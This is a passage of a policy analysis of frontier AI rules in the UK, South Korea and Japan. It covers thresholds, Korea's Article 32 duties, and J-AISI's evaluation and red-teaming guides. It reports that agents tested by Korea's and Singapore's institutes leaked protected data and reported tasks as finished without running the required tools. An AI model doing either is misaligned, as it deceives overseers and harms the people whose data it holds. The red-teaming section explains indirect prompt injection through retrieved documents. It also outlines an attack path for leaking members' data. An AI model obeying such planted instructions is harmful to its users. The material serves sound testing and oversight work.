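Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published its own assessment on 18 November. It stated that UK AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The table sets each of the ten gaps the committee listed beside the closest thing the government had offered by the end of November.

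| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest government measure |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | None; companies set their own thresholds |
| Statutory powers for access to models | Voluntary agreements |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Testing by consent; research on verification; one of Burnham's four principles |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | The institute's advice on best practice |
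| Safety evidence before release | The minister's appeal not to release what a company cannot control |
| Mandatory incident reporting | A duty to report serious attacks on essential services; near-miss reporting under consideration |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | None for AI models in general; ministers rejected a kill switch |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as open weights | A promise to pursue international cooperation |
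| Liability and redress | Not mentioned in the October statement |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An appeal to companies to listen to their scientists |

The finding that thresholds are missing is awkward for Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul meeting where ministers planned to work on shared ones. Companies currently decide which risks society should accept, but the committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament must do so.

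Unlike an offshore operator, an AI developer in Britain can go ahead without showing anyone an argument that its product is safe. This is odd, because the British institute has done more than any other to explain how a developer could write a safety case.

The power to stop a model matters most, because the other duties depend on it. Without it, officials could learn from a threshold or a safety case that a model is dangerous, but the developer would still decide how to respond.

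The committee proposes five approaches that would work together, because it does not think one law would be enough: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm resembles British workplace safety law, which sets a general obligation and leaves employers to work out how to meet it. Such a duty doesn't go out of date as quickly as a list of dangerous abilities. But courts usually enforce a general duty after something has gone wrong, which is too late for a pandemic. It would therefore also need thresholds or approval before release.

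### Consent or statute

Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, gave the government's answer on the BBC on 6 December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models because acting alone could restrict Britain's access to technology developed overseas. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that it "would be counterproductive" if a legal step led the country to lose access to frontier models.

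There is a real risk that a UK law would lead developers to delay or withhold models there, but the only available figures suggest the risk is modest. Smith cites research by GovAI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK has no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain the 7%. Even if the EU's frontier AI law accounted for the whole difference between the two rates, it would have affected four releases in every hundred, and European privacy and competition rules probably explain some of those. The effect of a UK law could be larger, because compulsory testing by a government laboratory would demand more of developers than most EU requirements do, and developers would lose less by staying out of the smaller UK market.

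A statute would not have settled the September dispute either. A law can require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but the company can comply by launching at home first and in Britain later. The law would then better protect British users from an untested model, but it would not give British scientists earlier access. The best argument for the voluntary arrangement is that early access depends on the developer's cooperation and the US government's tolerance, and a fight over legislation might reduce both.

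That argument applies to only one measure, though, and the committee listed ten gaps. Requiring companies to report incidents or protect employees who raise an alarm would give them little reason to keep a model out of Britain. The same is probably true of requiring a developer to file a safety case it has already written for its own executives. California already imposes legal duties on frontier developers, and the companies have not left, although California has more leverage than Britain because so many of them are based there.

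Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want to reduce the institute's dependence on early access by having it help build a British industry of independent testing firms, with the national accreditation body certifying those that meet its requirements. This would help a hospital or power company choose a system, and it wouldn't require permission from anyone in Washington. But a certified private tester would have the same problem as the institute with an unreleased frontier model, because the developer could still refuse access.

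According to Faisal, Reynolds also argued that no single country could deal with frontier AI through its own law. South Korea has nevertheless passed a law that places duties on developers of the models trained with the most computing power.

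## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its computing-power threshold

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. On 26 December 2024, its National Assembly passed the Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, known as the AI Basic Act. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the law firm Cooley notes that it also applies to systems outside the country if they affect users or markets inside it. An American developer with a large enough model therefore has legal duties to the Korean government, whereas its dealings with UK AISI are voluntary.

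Those duties take up little of the Act. The official English index from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists 17 articles on developing AI technology and the businesses around it, including support for start-ups, training data and data centres, and ten on ethics and trust. Only one of those ten, Article 32, deals specifically with the most powerful models. Because the Act is a framework law, a developer has to piece together its duties under Article 32 from four levels of text.

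### The Act, the decree, the notice and the guidelines

| Text | Position in 2026 | What it adds for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Act, Article 32 | In force since 22 January | Duties to find, assess and reduce risks, manage incidents and report to the minister |
| Enforcement Decree, Article 24 | In force since 22 January | The conditions that bring a model within Article 32 |
| Safety notice | Still a draft in August | How to count computing power, and when to report incidents |
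| Safety guidelines | Issued, without legal force | Methods, examples and forms |

The ministry released drafts of all the rules and guidance below the Act in September 2025. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that each level was supposed to make the one above it more concrete. But the optional guidance came out before the binding safety notice, which the ministry was still consulting on in August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. At that point, developers had a legal duty but only optional advice on how to meet it.

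The software industry group BSA, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, wanted the ministry to wait even longer. The ministry had set up a working group on improving the Act in March 2026, and BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) argued that companies would waste effort preparing for rules that might soon change.

Article 32 of the Act covers *high-performance AI*, which is defined mainly by how much computing went into training. Articles 33 to 35 cover *high-impact AI*, which is defined by where the system is used, for example in hiring, lending, health care, transport, drinking water or nuclear power. A system can belong to both categories, in which case both sets of duties apply, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. Article 31 sets separate transparency rules for high-impact and generative AI.

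The rules on high-impact AI are much more detailed. A company that offers such a system must carry out a risk management plan, prepare explanations of the system's results, protect users, put a person in charge of supervision and keep records for five years. It must also publish the main points of these measures, including the supervisor's contact details. If a company is unsure whether its system counts as high-impact, it can ask the ministry, which normally takes 30 days to decide. In September 2026 the government began revising its guidelines to make the criteria clearer, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026).

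### Three conditions, and a model must meet all of them

Article 32 applies to an AI system only if all of these are true:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It may have a widespread and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, states that a system must satisfy all three conditions. English summaries often omit this. Cooley's January 2026 overview treats every system above the compute threshold as high-performance AI. BSA's comments set out the three conditions correctly in one place, but elsewhere say that any AI trained above 10^26 operations is in scope. Some of the confusion may come from early drafts, since Baker Botts described the September 2025 package as covering systems above the threshold "or otherwise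 designated as frontier/high-risk".

A model must meet all three conditions to fall under Article 32, so the compute figure works as a minimum. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations stays outside the article whatever it can do, even though training compute is only a rough guide to ability. If any one condition were enough, officials could regulate a dangerous model that needed little computing to train. A developer whose model is above the minimum can still argue that it is not among the most advanced or does not threaten many people. A model might also drop out of Article 32 as newer ones overtake it, even though people are still using it.

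The condition about serious effects comes closest to a capability threshold, but it doesn't name an ability or a test. It is also slightly circular, because someone has to assess a model's risks to find out whether it could seriously affect many people's lives, and Article 32 requires risk assessment only of models that already meet the conditions. Company frameworks avoid this problem because companies test their models first.

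The figure is a cumulative total of 10^26 operations, but it is also commonly misdescribed as 10^26 operations "per second". An English version of the press release that launched the draft decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes this mistake in its main text, although its annex correctly gives a total. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because FLOPs, with a small "s", usually means a number of operations, while FLOPS means operations per second.

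A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so a developer would reach 10^26 operations by averaging about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second. If the threshold were 10^26 operations per second, the developer would need computers more than eight million times as fast, and no model would qualify.

### Counting the operations

The guidelines drafted in September 2025 listed three ways to calculate the total computation used in training: estimating it from theory, estimating it statistically from measurements, and reading it from hardware logs. The draft notice of August 2026 counts all training-related computation, including preparing the data and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose). A company may leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's abilities, but BSA complained that the draft does not define this phrase.

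Fine-tuning can also place the duty on a company other than the original developer. Under the draft notice, a business that modifies an AI system substantially enough to bring it within Article 32 takes on all the duties. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a customer trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so if the other two conditions hold, the customer has to find and reduce risks over the model's whole life cycle, and the original developer has no duties under Article 32.

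BSA objected that the customer cannot see the original training data or test results and would have to assess somebody else's choices. BSA wanted the customer's duties to cover only the risks created by the customer's own changes. This seems right, but it would leave nobody responsible under Article 32 for the risks in the original model. A better rule would probably require the original developer to pass on its evidence.

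The ministry does not seem to have publicly identified any model as meeting all three conditions. 김's November 2026 account explains the duties but names no model or company they apply to. Developers may have reported to the minister privately, or none may have had to report yet.

### Where the 10^26 came from

When it published the draft decree for comment on 12 November 2025, the ministry said it had set the threshold after considering advances in AI technology and overseas regulation, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". A note in the annex lists the thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10^25) and California's frontier AI law (10^26).

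This is unusually good evidence of borrowing, because officials cited a source and the number is arbitrary. It is less clear which American rule they had in mind. The best-known one was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the day before South Korea promulgated its Act. The only American source in the annex is a California law, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, three weeks after the Korean ministry released a draft decree that already contained the number. Officials could have seen the California bill before the draft came out, but more likely the Korean and Californian figures both come from the executive order.

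South Korea's drafters took their computing-power threshold from a government source rather than using the companies' capability thresholds, which they could easily access. A compute total is simpler for a ministry to administer because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and no one has to agree on how to test a model for biological weapons capabilities.

The ministry also chose the looser of two foreign thresholds. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, is above the EU's threshold but below South Korea's. This fits the ministry's stated approach of focusing on promotion rather than regulation and imposing only the minimum necessary requirements.

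The extra conditions look more domestic in origin. The one about life, physical safety and fundamental rights closely follows the Act's own definition of high-impact AI. Officials appear to have combined, in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense, an American compute threshold with a Korean test of harm. The resulting rule is narrower than the American executive order, under which crossing the compute threshold was enough to require a report.

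### What Article 32 requires

A developer covered by Article 32 must find, assess and reduce risks throughout its AI's life cycle. It must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results of both duties to the Minister of Science and ICT. The table compares these duties with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Element | Company frameworks | Korean law and draft notice |
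|---|---|---|
| Dangers to look for | Named abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon | Any risk to life, body or fundamental rights |
| Response to a dangerous result | Safeguards specified in advance, or a required level of safety | The developer must reduce the risk, by means it chooses |
| Incidents | The company's own monitoring and response | Monitoring, response and a first report to the ministry within 24 hours |
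| Who receives the evidence | The company's executives, with some publication | The minister |
| Halt | Promised in some circumstances | No such duty in Article 32 |

The duties to identify risks early, monitor systems after release and prepare for incidents resemble parts of a company framework, but also most modern risk management, so they are weak evidence that anyone copied a company. The September 2025 drafts related their requirements to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and Korean industry standards. Baker Botts mentions no company framework among them.

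Article 32 doesn't tie particular findings to particular responses. A developer whose tests show that its model would help somebody build a biological weapon must reduce the risk and report what it did. But the article doesn't specify how far the risk has to fall before release, and it doesn't require the developer to hold the model back until then, although the ministry could later order a service to stop.

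Some of the companies' ideas do appear in the non-binding guidance. According to Baker Botts, the September 2025 drafts covered red-teaming and advised operators to stop or roll back problematic releases "as needed", and to update their "safety cases" after an incident. "Safety case" may not be the ministry's own term, since it comes from the American law firm's summary. If it was, South Korea borrowed the term for a file that a company keeps up to date without needing a regulator to accept it.

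The developer must tell the minister which risks it found and what it did about them, but unlike in a safety case, it does not have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The September 2025 draft of the notice set a deadline of three months for the first report, with further reports due once a year, within one month of a major change or a newly found risk, and within seven days of a serious incident. These reports regularly inform the Korean government about developers' risk management, while British officials get such information only by agreement.

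Incident reporting is the strictest part, and the ministry tightened it between drafts. The August 2026 version requires a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident, an account of the initial response within seven days of that report, and a final report within 15 days. The final report must explain the cause, the scale of harm and the plan to prevent a repeat. California generally allows 15 days and requires a report within 24 hours only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, allows 72 hours.

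BSA argued that 15 days is too short to establish what went wrong, which is plausible for a model whose developers do not fully understand its behaviour. The draft defines an incident as a case in which a risk "is actually realized", or serious harm to public safety arises, because of a malfunction or similar cause. BSA warned that this definition could backfire, because a company has a reason to keep its list of risks short if every risk on it can later become a reportable incident.

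The definition may also be too narrow to cover misuse, a major concern in company frameworks. When a model works correctly and gives a criminal what he asked for, it is debatable whether that counts as a "malfunction" or a "similar cause". The definition may also exclude cases where an AI agent escapes from a test but harms nobody, though regulators could learn most from this kind of event.

### Fines, orders and the grace period

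The penalties are small. Cooley lists fines of up to 30 million won, about US$21,000, for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, refusing an inspection or disobeying a corrective order. Failing to assess a model's risks is not on that list, so a developer that ignores Article 32 appears to risk a fine only if it also refuses an inspection or disobeys a corrective order.

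Foreign developers without an office in the country must appoint a representative, which makes them easier to reach, if they have annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of more than a million daily Korean users. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) also lists companies that the ministry has fined for disobeying a corrective order. The representative helps submit the Article 32 results. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of one year's revenue, which is too small to determine whether it complies.

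The ministry's power to issue orders matters more. Cooley reports that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, a power British ministers lack for AI models in general. This is the closest the Korean system comes to a halt, but unlike an if-then commitment, it depends on an official deciding to use it. The power also applies to services, so it would do little about a model that is still in training or used only by the developer's staff.

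The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year during which it will generally not investigate companies, issue corrective orders or impose fines, so ordinary enforcement will begin no earlier than late January 2027. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the ministry can still act in very exceptional cases involving serious social problems, such as loss of life or human rights violations. During the grace period, the ministry is therefore unlikely to investigate a developer for skipping its risk assessment unless serious harm has already occurred.

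### The safety institute's test results

Article 12 of the Act gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis. The institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. It tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, according to ZDNet Korea (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*).

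Until June 2026, outsiders could learn little from this work. In May the institute published a list of the 42 models and the kinds of tests it had run, but no results. The main exception was an earlier evaluation of Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. 이 writes that people in the industry attribute the lack of published results partly to embarrassment, because detailed results would have shown how far Korean models lagged behind the best foreign ones. Some of those Korean models come from a project that the ministry leads.

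Lord Cullen's objection to one department both promoting an industry and policing its safety applies in South Korea, where the same ministry builds up national AI models, oversees the institute that tests them and enforces the Act. The ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure next year and less than 30 billion on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, according to figures that lawmaker Lee Ju-hee released in October (박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*).

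On 15 June 2026 the institute published its first report with detailed results. The report covers a joint test with Singapore's institute of whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work. Some agents that were good at their tasks still looked up, forwarded or disclosed information they should have protected. Others reported a job as finished when they had not run the tools it required. The report labels the models only as A, B and C, so customers cannot identify them.

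The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish almost everything from then on unless the company concerned refuses, so a developer can still keep a bad result private. An agent that leaks data also poses a different danger from one that helps make a weapon. Neither the list nor the joint report sets a score at which a developer must act.

The institute's access to the leading American companies depends on agreements, as in Britain. The ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 that covers safety frameworks and testing methods. The institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June, and the ministry signed another with Anthropic the next day that includes red-teaming of autonomous agents. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026) describes an October visit to the institute, which was building a national system for evaluating AI safety. If that system produces agreed tests, the ministry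 could use them to make Article 32's condition about serious effects measurable.

### Naver's framework

Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, signed the Seoul commitments and published an AI Safety Framework in June 2024. It plans to check its most capable systems for loss-of-control risks every three months, and sooner if their performance rises sixfold.

Anthropic's 2023 policy also combined a three-month interval with the number six, though it used the six as a testing margin. These two matches suggest that Naver's drafters had read Anthropic's policy or something based on it. The Korean government borrowed from other governments, and neither number appears in the ministry's conditions for Article 32.

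### Critics on both sides

김 and 오마르 (2025) praised the Act's support for industry in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. But they argued that the compute thresholds, labelling rules and high-impact category add administrative burden instead of real accountability, and they wanted the National Assembly to restructure the law.

The criticism is partly right, because a developer can meet Article 32 by submitting a competent report about a dangerous model. But the reports are the system's only way of informing the government about such models before something goes wrong, so removing them would reduce accountability further unless something stronger replaced them.

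Other critics think the rules are too weak. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports complaints that the decree limited the high-impact category to the ten areas already in the Act, that it left out AI for surveillance, and that penalties would come too late. These critics were concerned mainly with how employers, police and lenders use AI, so adding a capability threshold to Article 32 would not address their complaints.

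The ministry defended the grace period as time for companies to prepare, and offered a help desk and money towards the cost of certification and impact assessments. It also counts compliance with equivalent duties in other laws, such as those on digital medical products, as compliance with the Act. It has been more open to changing the threshold. BSA, which sits on the working group, expects the group to consider whether total compute is still the right criterion, whether the duty should apply to models or to the systems people build from them, and who should be responsible for meeting it.

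Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, took a much firmer line against any general slowdown. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies, including Amodei, called for developers to pace their work so that safety measures could catch up. Bae replied on social media that South Korea was in no position to slow down, as 안 (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'*. He argued that a leading country can slow down without losing much, whereas a country trying to catch up cannot. He also wanted brakes that work, but did not propose a rule for when a developer must use them. The ministry is therefore unlikely to see the lack of a duty to halt in Article 32 as an oversight it should correct.

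### The 2026 amendments

The National Assembly first amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it came into force. Some of the amendments needed a revised decree and were due to take effect on 21 July 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a package to promote the industry, which covers the use of AI in the public sector and widens the groups, such as job seekers and farmers, that the state should help to use AI.

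Lawmakers returned to safety in the summer of 2026, introducing nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Another would require security reviews before public bodies use AI. Others deal with training data, labels on AI-generated content, children, and AI that assigns work to employees.

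On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed the bill that comes closest to setting a capability threshold. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argued that current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks a separate safety regime for high-risk models. Article 32 was supposed to be roughly that regime, so the sponsors either overlooked it or did not think it would cover the models that worried them.

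The bill would let officials designate a model because of the danger it poses, however little computing it took to train. At present, a model falls outside Article 32 if its training total is too low, and the state can't change that without amending the decree. Officials would need evidence of the danger, which would make the institute's tests far more important. Designation would still be only the "if" in an if-then rule, and its value would depend on what the bill's word "manage" allowed officials to require. In early August, seven of the nine bills were with the Assembly's science committee and the other two were still open for public comment.

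On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for all future AI legislation, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee was reacting to the 477 bills mentioning AI that lawmakers had proposed in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Under the principles, ministries should amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. Defence and national security are an exception, because the Basic Act does not cover them.

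The committee would rather clarify existing standards for companies than add duties. Kim Sung-won's bill fits the preference for amending the Basic Act, but it would probably add duties for any developer whose model the state designated. The committee left room for urgent laws if the misuse of AI begins to pose a real threat to people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and existing law is inadequate. That is an if-then commitment by the government itself. In 김's account, it includes no measure of when the condition is met, so ministers would have to decide that during an emergency.

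## Japan's evaluation and red-teaming guides

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. Like South Korea's AI law, it is a framework law, but it has no fines and no article on the most powerful models. Official advice on testing comes from Japan's safety institute, J-AISI, which has written two voluntary guides, one on what developers should evaluate and one on how to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

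### The Promotion Act and the guidance around it

The Promotion Act mostly assigns duties to the government. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, and requires a basic plan for AI. Article 13 calls for a guideline on responsible development and use, in line with international norms such as the Hiroshima code. Under Article 16, the state studies cases in which improper uses of AI have harmed people's rights and interests, and can then give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the Act has no penalty for those that don't. Japan's laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply to AI.

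The cabinet adopted the basic plan in December 2025, and the government issued the Article 13 guideline the same month. The plan's central theme is "trustworthy AI", and it presents combining innovation with safety as a way for Japan's AI industry to succeed, according to slides by the Japan Digital Health Alliance (2026).

Two ministries published version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March 2026, according to Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026). These guidelines are separate from the Article 13 guideline and older than the Act. J-AISI based its guides on them and adopted their definition of AI safety, which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as physical harm. Under that definition, a chatbot that discriminates between job applicants has a safety problem, as does one that helps a terrorist.

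J-AISI's director, 村上 (2026), describes the institute's purpose in *AISIの活動紹介* as helping to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The director also lists national security among its roles, including early action against AI-related events that endanger people's lives and property. Severe harm is therefore part of J-AISI's job, although its guides contain little about it.

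### Ten things to evaluate

The Japan AI Safety Institute published version 1.00 of its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* on 18 September 2024. The guide covers systems built around a large language model, such as a company's customer-service chatbot, and sets out ten perspectives for evaluating them. For each perspective, it describes the state a developer should aim for, the risks of falling short and some sample checks. A revision in March 2025 added checks for systems that handle images. Version 1.20, published on 7 July 2026, extended the guide to AI agents, which plan and act on their own using outside tools.

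| Perspective | Sample checks in version 1.00 | Added for agents in version 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | Does the system withhold information useful for cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons? | Can it detect and block harmful information that passes between the agent and outside systems? |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Do different systems agree on a factual question? Can users tell that an AI produced the answer? | A warning that errors can grow over many steps, but no new check |
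| Fairness and inclusion | Do answers stay the same when only a person's attributes, such as race or gender, change? | Can the developer detect bias that builds up in an agent's memory or spreads between agents? |
| High-risk and unintended use | Does the system avoid harming life, body or property when someone uses it for the wrong purpose? | Can a person step in when the agent attempts a high-risk task, such as automated trading? |
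| Privacy protection | Can an outsider recover personal data from the system's answers? | Can the agent reach only the information it needs? |
| Security | Does the system resist prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into its input? | Can the developer detect a change in the agent's goals that such instructions caused? |
| Explainability | Does the system show the sources or reasoning behind an answer? | Can the developer obtain the agent's written reasoning? |
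| Robustness | Does a repeated question get a consistent answer? | A warning about unstable output, but no new check |
| Data quality | Is the data accurate, balanced and free of information useful for attacks? | Nothing |
| Verifiability | Do logs and model cards (short technical descriptions of a model) allow somebody to check the other nine? | Nothing |

The managers who develop or supply a system are its main evaluators. A company that trains a model evaluates the data and the model, and a company that builds a product on it evaluates the product. J-AISI considers it useful to bring in experts from inside or outside the company who did not work on the system, and gives third-party evaluators a "complementary" role. It expects outside evaluation to develop much as auditing did in accounting. Executives have final responsibility. Companies should repeat the evaluation at suitable points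 during development, supply and use.

J-AISI sets no passing score for any of its ten evaluation perspectives. For toxicity, fluency and several other measures, it asks only whether the score shows "problems". Two companies could therefore get the same toxicity score and both follow the guide, even if one released its chatbot and the other withdrew it.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版)概要* (2026), a set of slides summarising its guide to evaluation perspectives on AI safety, names five foreign documents as sources: two from the United States, two from Singapore, and the interim version of an international scientific report published by the UK. No AI company's framework is among the sources. J-AISI also took a footnote on what counts as a societal risk from a British paper introducing UK AISI. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms this is a combination, since the guide adds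 foreign material to a base of domestic business guidelines.

### What changed for agents

For the July 2026 revision, J-AISI's staff extracted more than 200 descriptions of risk from 34 documents and sorted them by which part of an agent goes wrong and who or what is harmed. Some were new risks, and others were old risks that agents made worse. This led the staff to add an eleventh perspective, "observation and control", which has separate parts for an agent's autonomous behaviour and its dealings with the outside world.

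The older checks rely mainly on testing a system before release and fixing what the tests find. J-AISI's version 1.20 says this may not work for agents, because their behaviour over many steps is too hard to predict. It therefore combines prevention, observation and control. To take an invented example, if a company used an agent to pay invoices, prevention would mean letting the agent read invoices and prepare payments but not change a supplier's bank details. Observation would mean logging every tool the agent uses and noticing when its actions drift from what the user wanted. Control would mean that an employee could stop the agent when something looked wrong.

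J-AISI recommends that evaluators check these measures by reading the design documents to see whether the permissions are right, and by attacking the agent as it runs in a realistic test environment to see whether the alarms go off and the stop mechanism works. The second check matters more, because a design document can describe a stop mechanism that was never built.

Version 1.20 also suggests recording an agent's written reasoning, but acknowledges an argument that, for safety reasons, developers should not store it. As a compromise, it proposes encrypting the record and opening it only after the agent has strayed from its goal or misbehaved.

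An appendix classifies agents by autonomy and reach. Autonomy ranges from assistants that follow instructions to systems that work without continuous supervision. Reach ranges from looking up information, through changing data in other computer systems, to operating physical machines. J-AISI says the nature and size of the risk depend on both. This is fairly close to a set of tiers, but J-AISI attaches no duties to any combination. A fully autonomous agent that controls industrial equipment faces the same voluntary checks as an assistant that drafts emails, although J-AISI advises managers to take the difference into account.

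### The red-teaming guide and a leaking database

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) first published its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* in September 2024 and released version 1.10 in 2025. For the revision, J-AISI attacked a working system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to a language model to use in its answer. Many companies build their internal assistants this way.

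The guide divides red teaming into three processes with 15 steps. The first is planning and preparation (steps 1 to 5). Management approves a proposal, finds a budget and, if the company lacks the skills, hires outside attackers. The lead attacker should be independent of the managers who run the system. The team then studies how the system works and decides how much the attackers may know about it. If the company uses someone else's commercial model, the attackers can usually test the model only from the outside, because they can't see its training data or internal workings. The team also decides whether to attack the live service or a copy, and whom to call if the exercise causes damage.

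The attacks themselves take up steps 6 to 10. The guide works through the case of an organisation whose model consults an internal database that contains confidential information about its members. The team first writes a risk scenario, which here is that the model reveals one member's information to another. It then turns this into an attack scenario by asking how an attacker would get past each stage of the system:

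- Before the model answers, does the database contain more confidential information about members than it needs?
- When an attacker posing as a member asks the right question, does the model reveal somebody else's information?
- If it does, do the filters on its output catch the information, or does it reach the attacker?

An attacker could also plant instructions in a document that the system will later retrieve, so that an employee's ordinary question triggers the attack. J-AISI calls this indirect prompt injection. Testers who only typed hostile questions into the chat window would miss it, so J-AISI tells them to attack the whole system, not just the model.

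The attackers work in three rounds. First, they try a wide range of known attacks, often with automated tools, to see which ones work on the model. Experts check the apparent successes by hand because the tools report many false ones. Next, the team decides what harmful output would damage the rest of the system and works backwards to an input that might produce it. Finally, they run the complete attack and adjust it as the system responds. They keep logs and screenshots so they can repeat a successful attack later and confirm that the fix worked.

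As with the UK institute's inability arguments, a few failed attempts are weak evidence. J-AISI advises teams to set the number of attempts in advance but does not suggest a figure. An attack that works 2% of the time needs about 149 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. J-AISI also warns that even if every attack fails, real attackers may still succeed, since they have more time and resources than the team.

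In the third process (steps 11 to 15), the team analyses the results, writes a report, reviews it with others in the organisation and presents the final version. The development manager then draws up an improvement plan, and the company follows up, attacking the system again if necessary.

J-AISI says the first round of testing should in principle take place before release. It presents early testing partly as a way to prevent release delays, since problems cost less to fix when developers find them early. This reasoning suits problems such as data leaks, but under company safety frameworks a bad test result is sometimes meant to delay release. The guide has no step at which anyone decides whether to release the system.

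### Free software and the missing pass marks

In September 2025 J-AISI released an "AI safety evaluation environment", free open-source software for putting the two guides into practice. The following month it set up a task force to improve the software, with members including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Microsoft and the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks. The members tried the tools, and J-AISI published the results in April 2026 in its *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report*.

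The task force found that "clear evaluation thresholds are not yet established". As a result, people who approve AI systems often lack confidence in their decisions, which may delay or prevent companies' adoption of generative AI. The task force suggested clarifying which standards should be mandatory minimums and which should only be recommended, depending on the risk. It also considered whether companies could set clear thresholds for their own use, but noted that someone would have to validate the numbers and get colleagues to agree on them.

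The Japanese companies wanted a pass mark that would let them go ahead, whereas a capability threshold triggers extra safeguards. The task force's opening slide treats "safe but inconvenient AI" as a failure alongside unsafe AI, and the task force recommends designing AI safety as an "accelerator" of adoption. This is reasonable, since a hospital that rejects a useful tool out of vague unease also does harm. But a pass mark for ordinary products would not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

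The task force also interviewed four experts, mainly on law and business practice. They concluded, among other things, that evaluation results should be usable as evidence that a company had exercised reasonable due diligence. This would give the tests some legal weight without a new statute, because a company facing a lawsuit could show its records to a court.

### Thresholds, if-then rules and safety cases in the guides

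In version 1.20, the Japanese word for threshold appears only in passages about software that sorts harmless images from hostile ones. An appendix explains that the software misses attacks if the threshold is too high and blocks harmless images if it is too low. Companies face a similar trade-off when they set a capability threshold, but J-AISI does not apply the idea to models.

The guides contain a few if-then rules about incidents. Under the red-teaming guide, a team that finds an urgent and critical vulnerability must tell the relevant parties at once, before the final report. The team also agrees on "stop/go criteria" for halting the exercise, for example if it is disrupting a live service, but these do not cover halting the AI system itself. Version 1.20 includes a check on whether a person can stop an agent that behaves abnormally during a high-risk task. Developers define in advance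 which tasks are high-risk, and J-AISI's examples include deleting files and gaining higher access rights. The trigger is the agent's behavior on a particular occasion, whereas a company's capability threshold would apply earlier, once the model is able to do something, whether or not it has done it.

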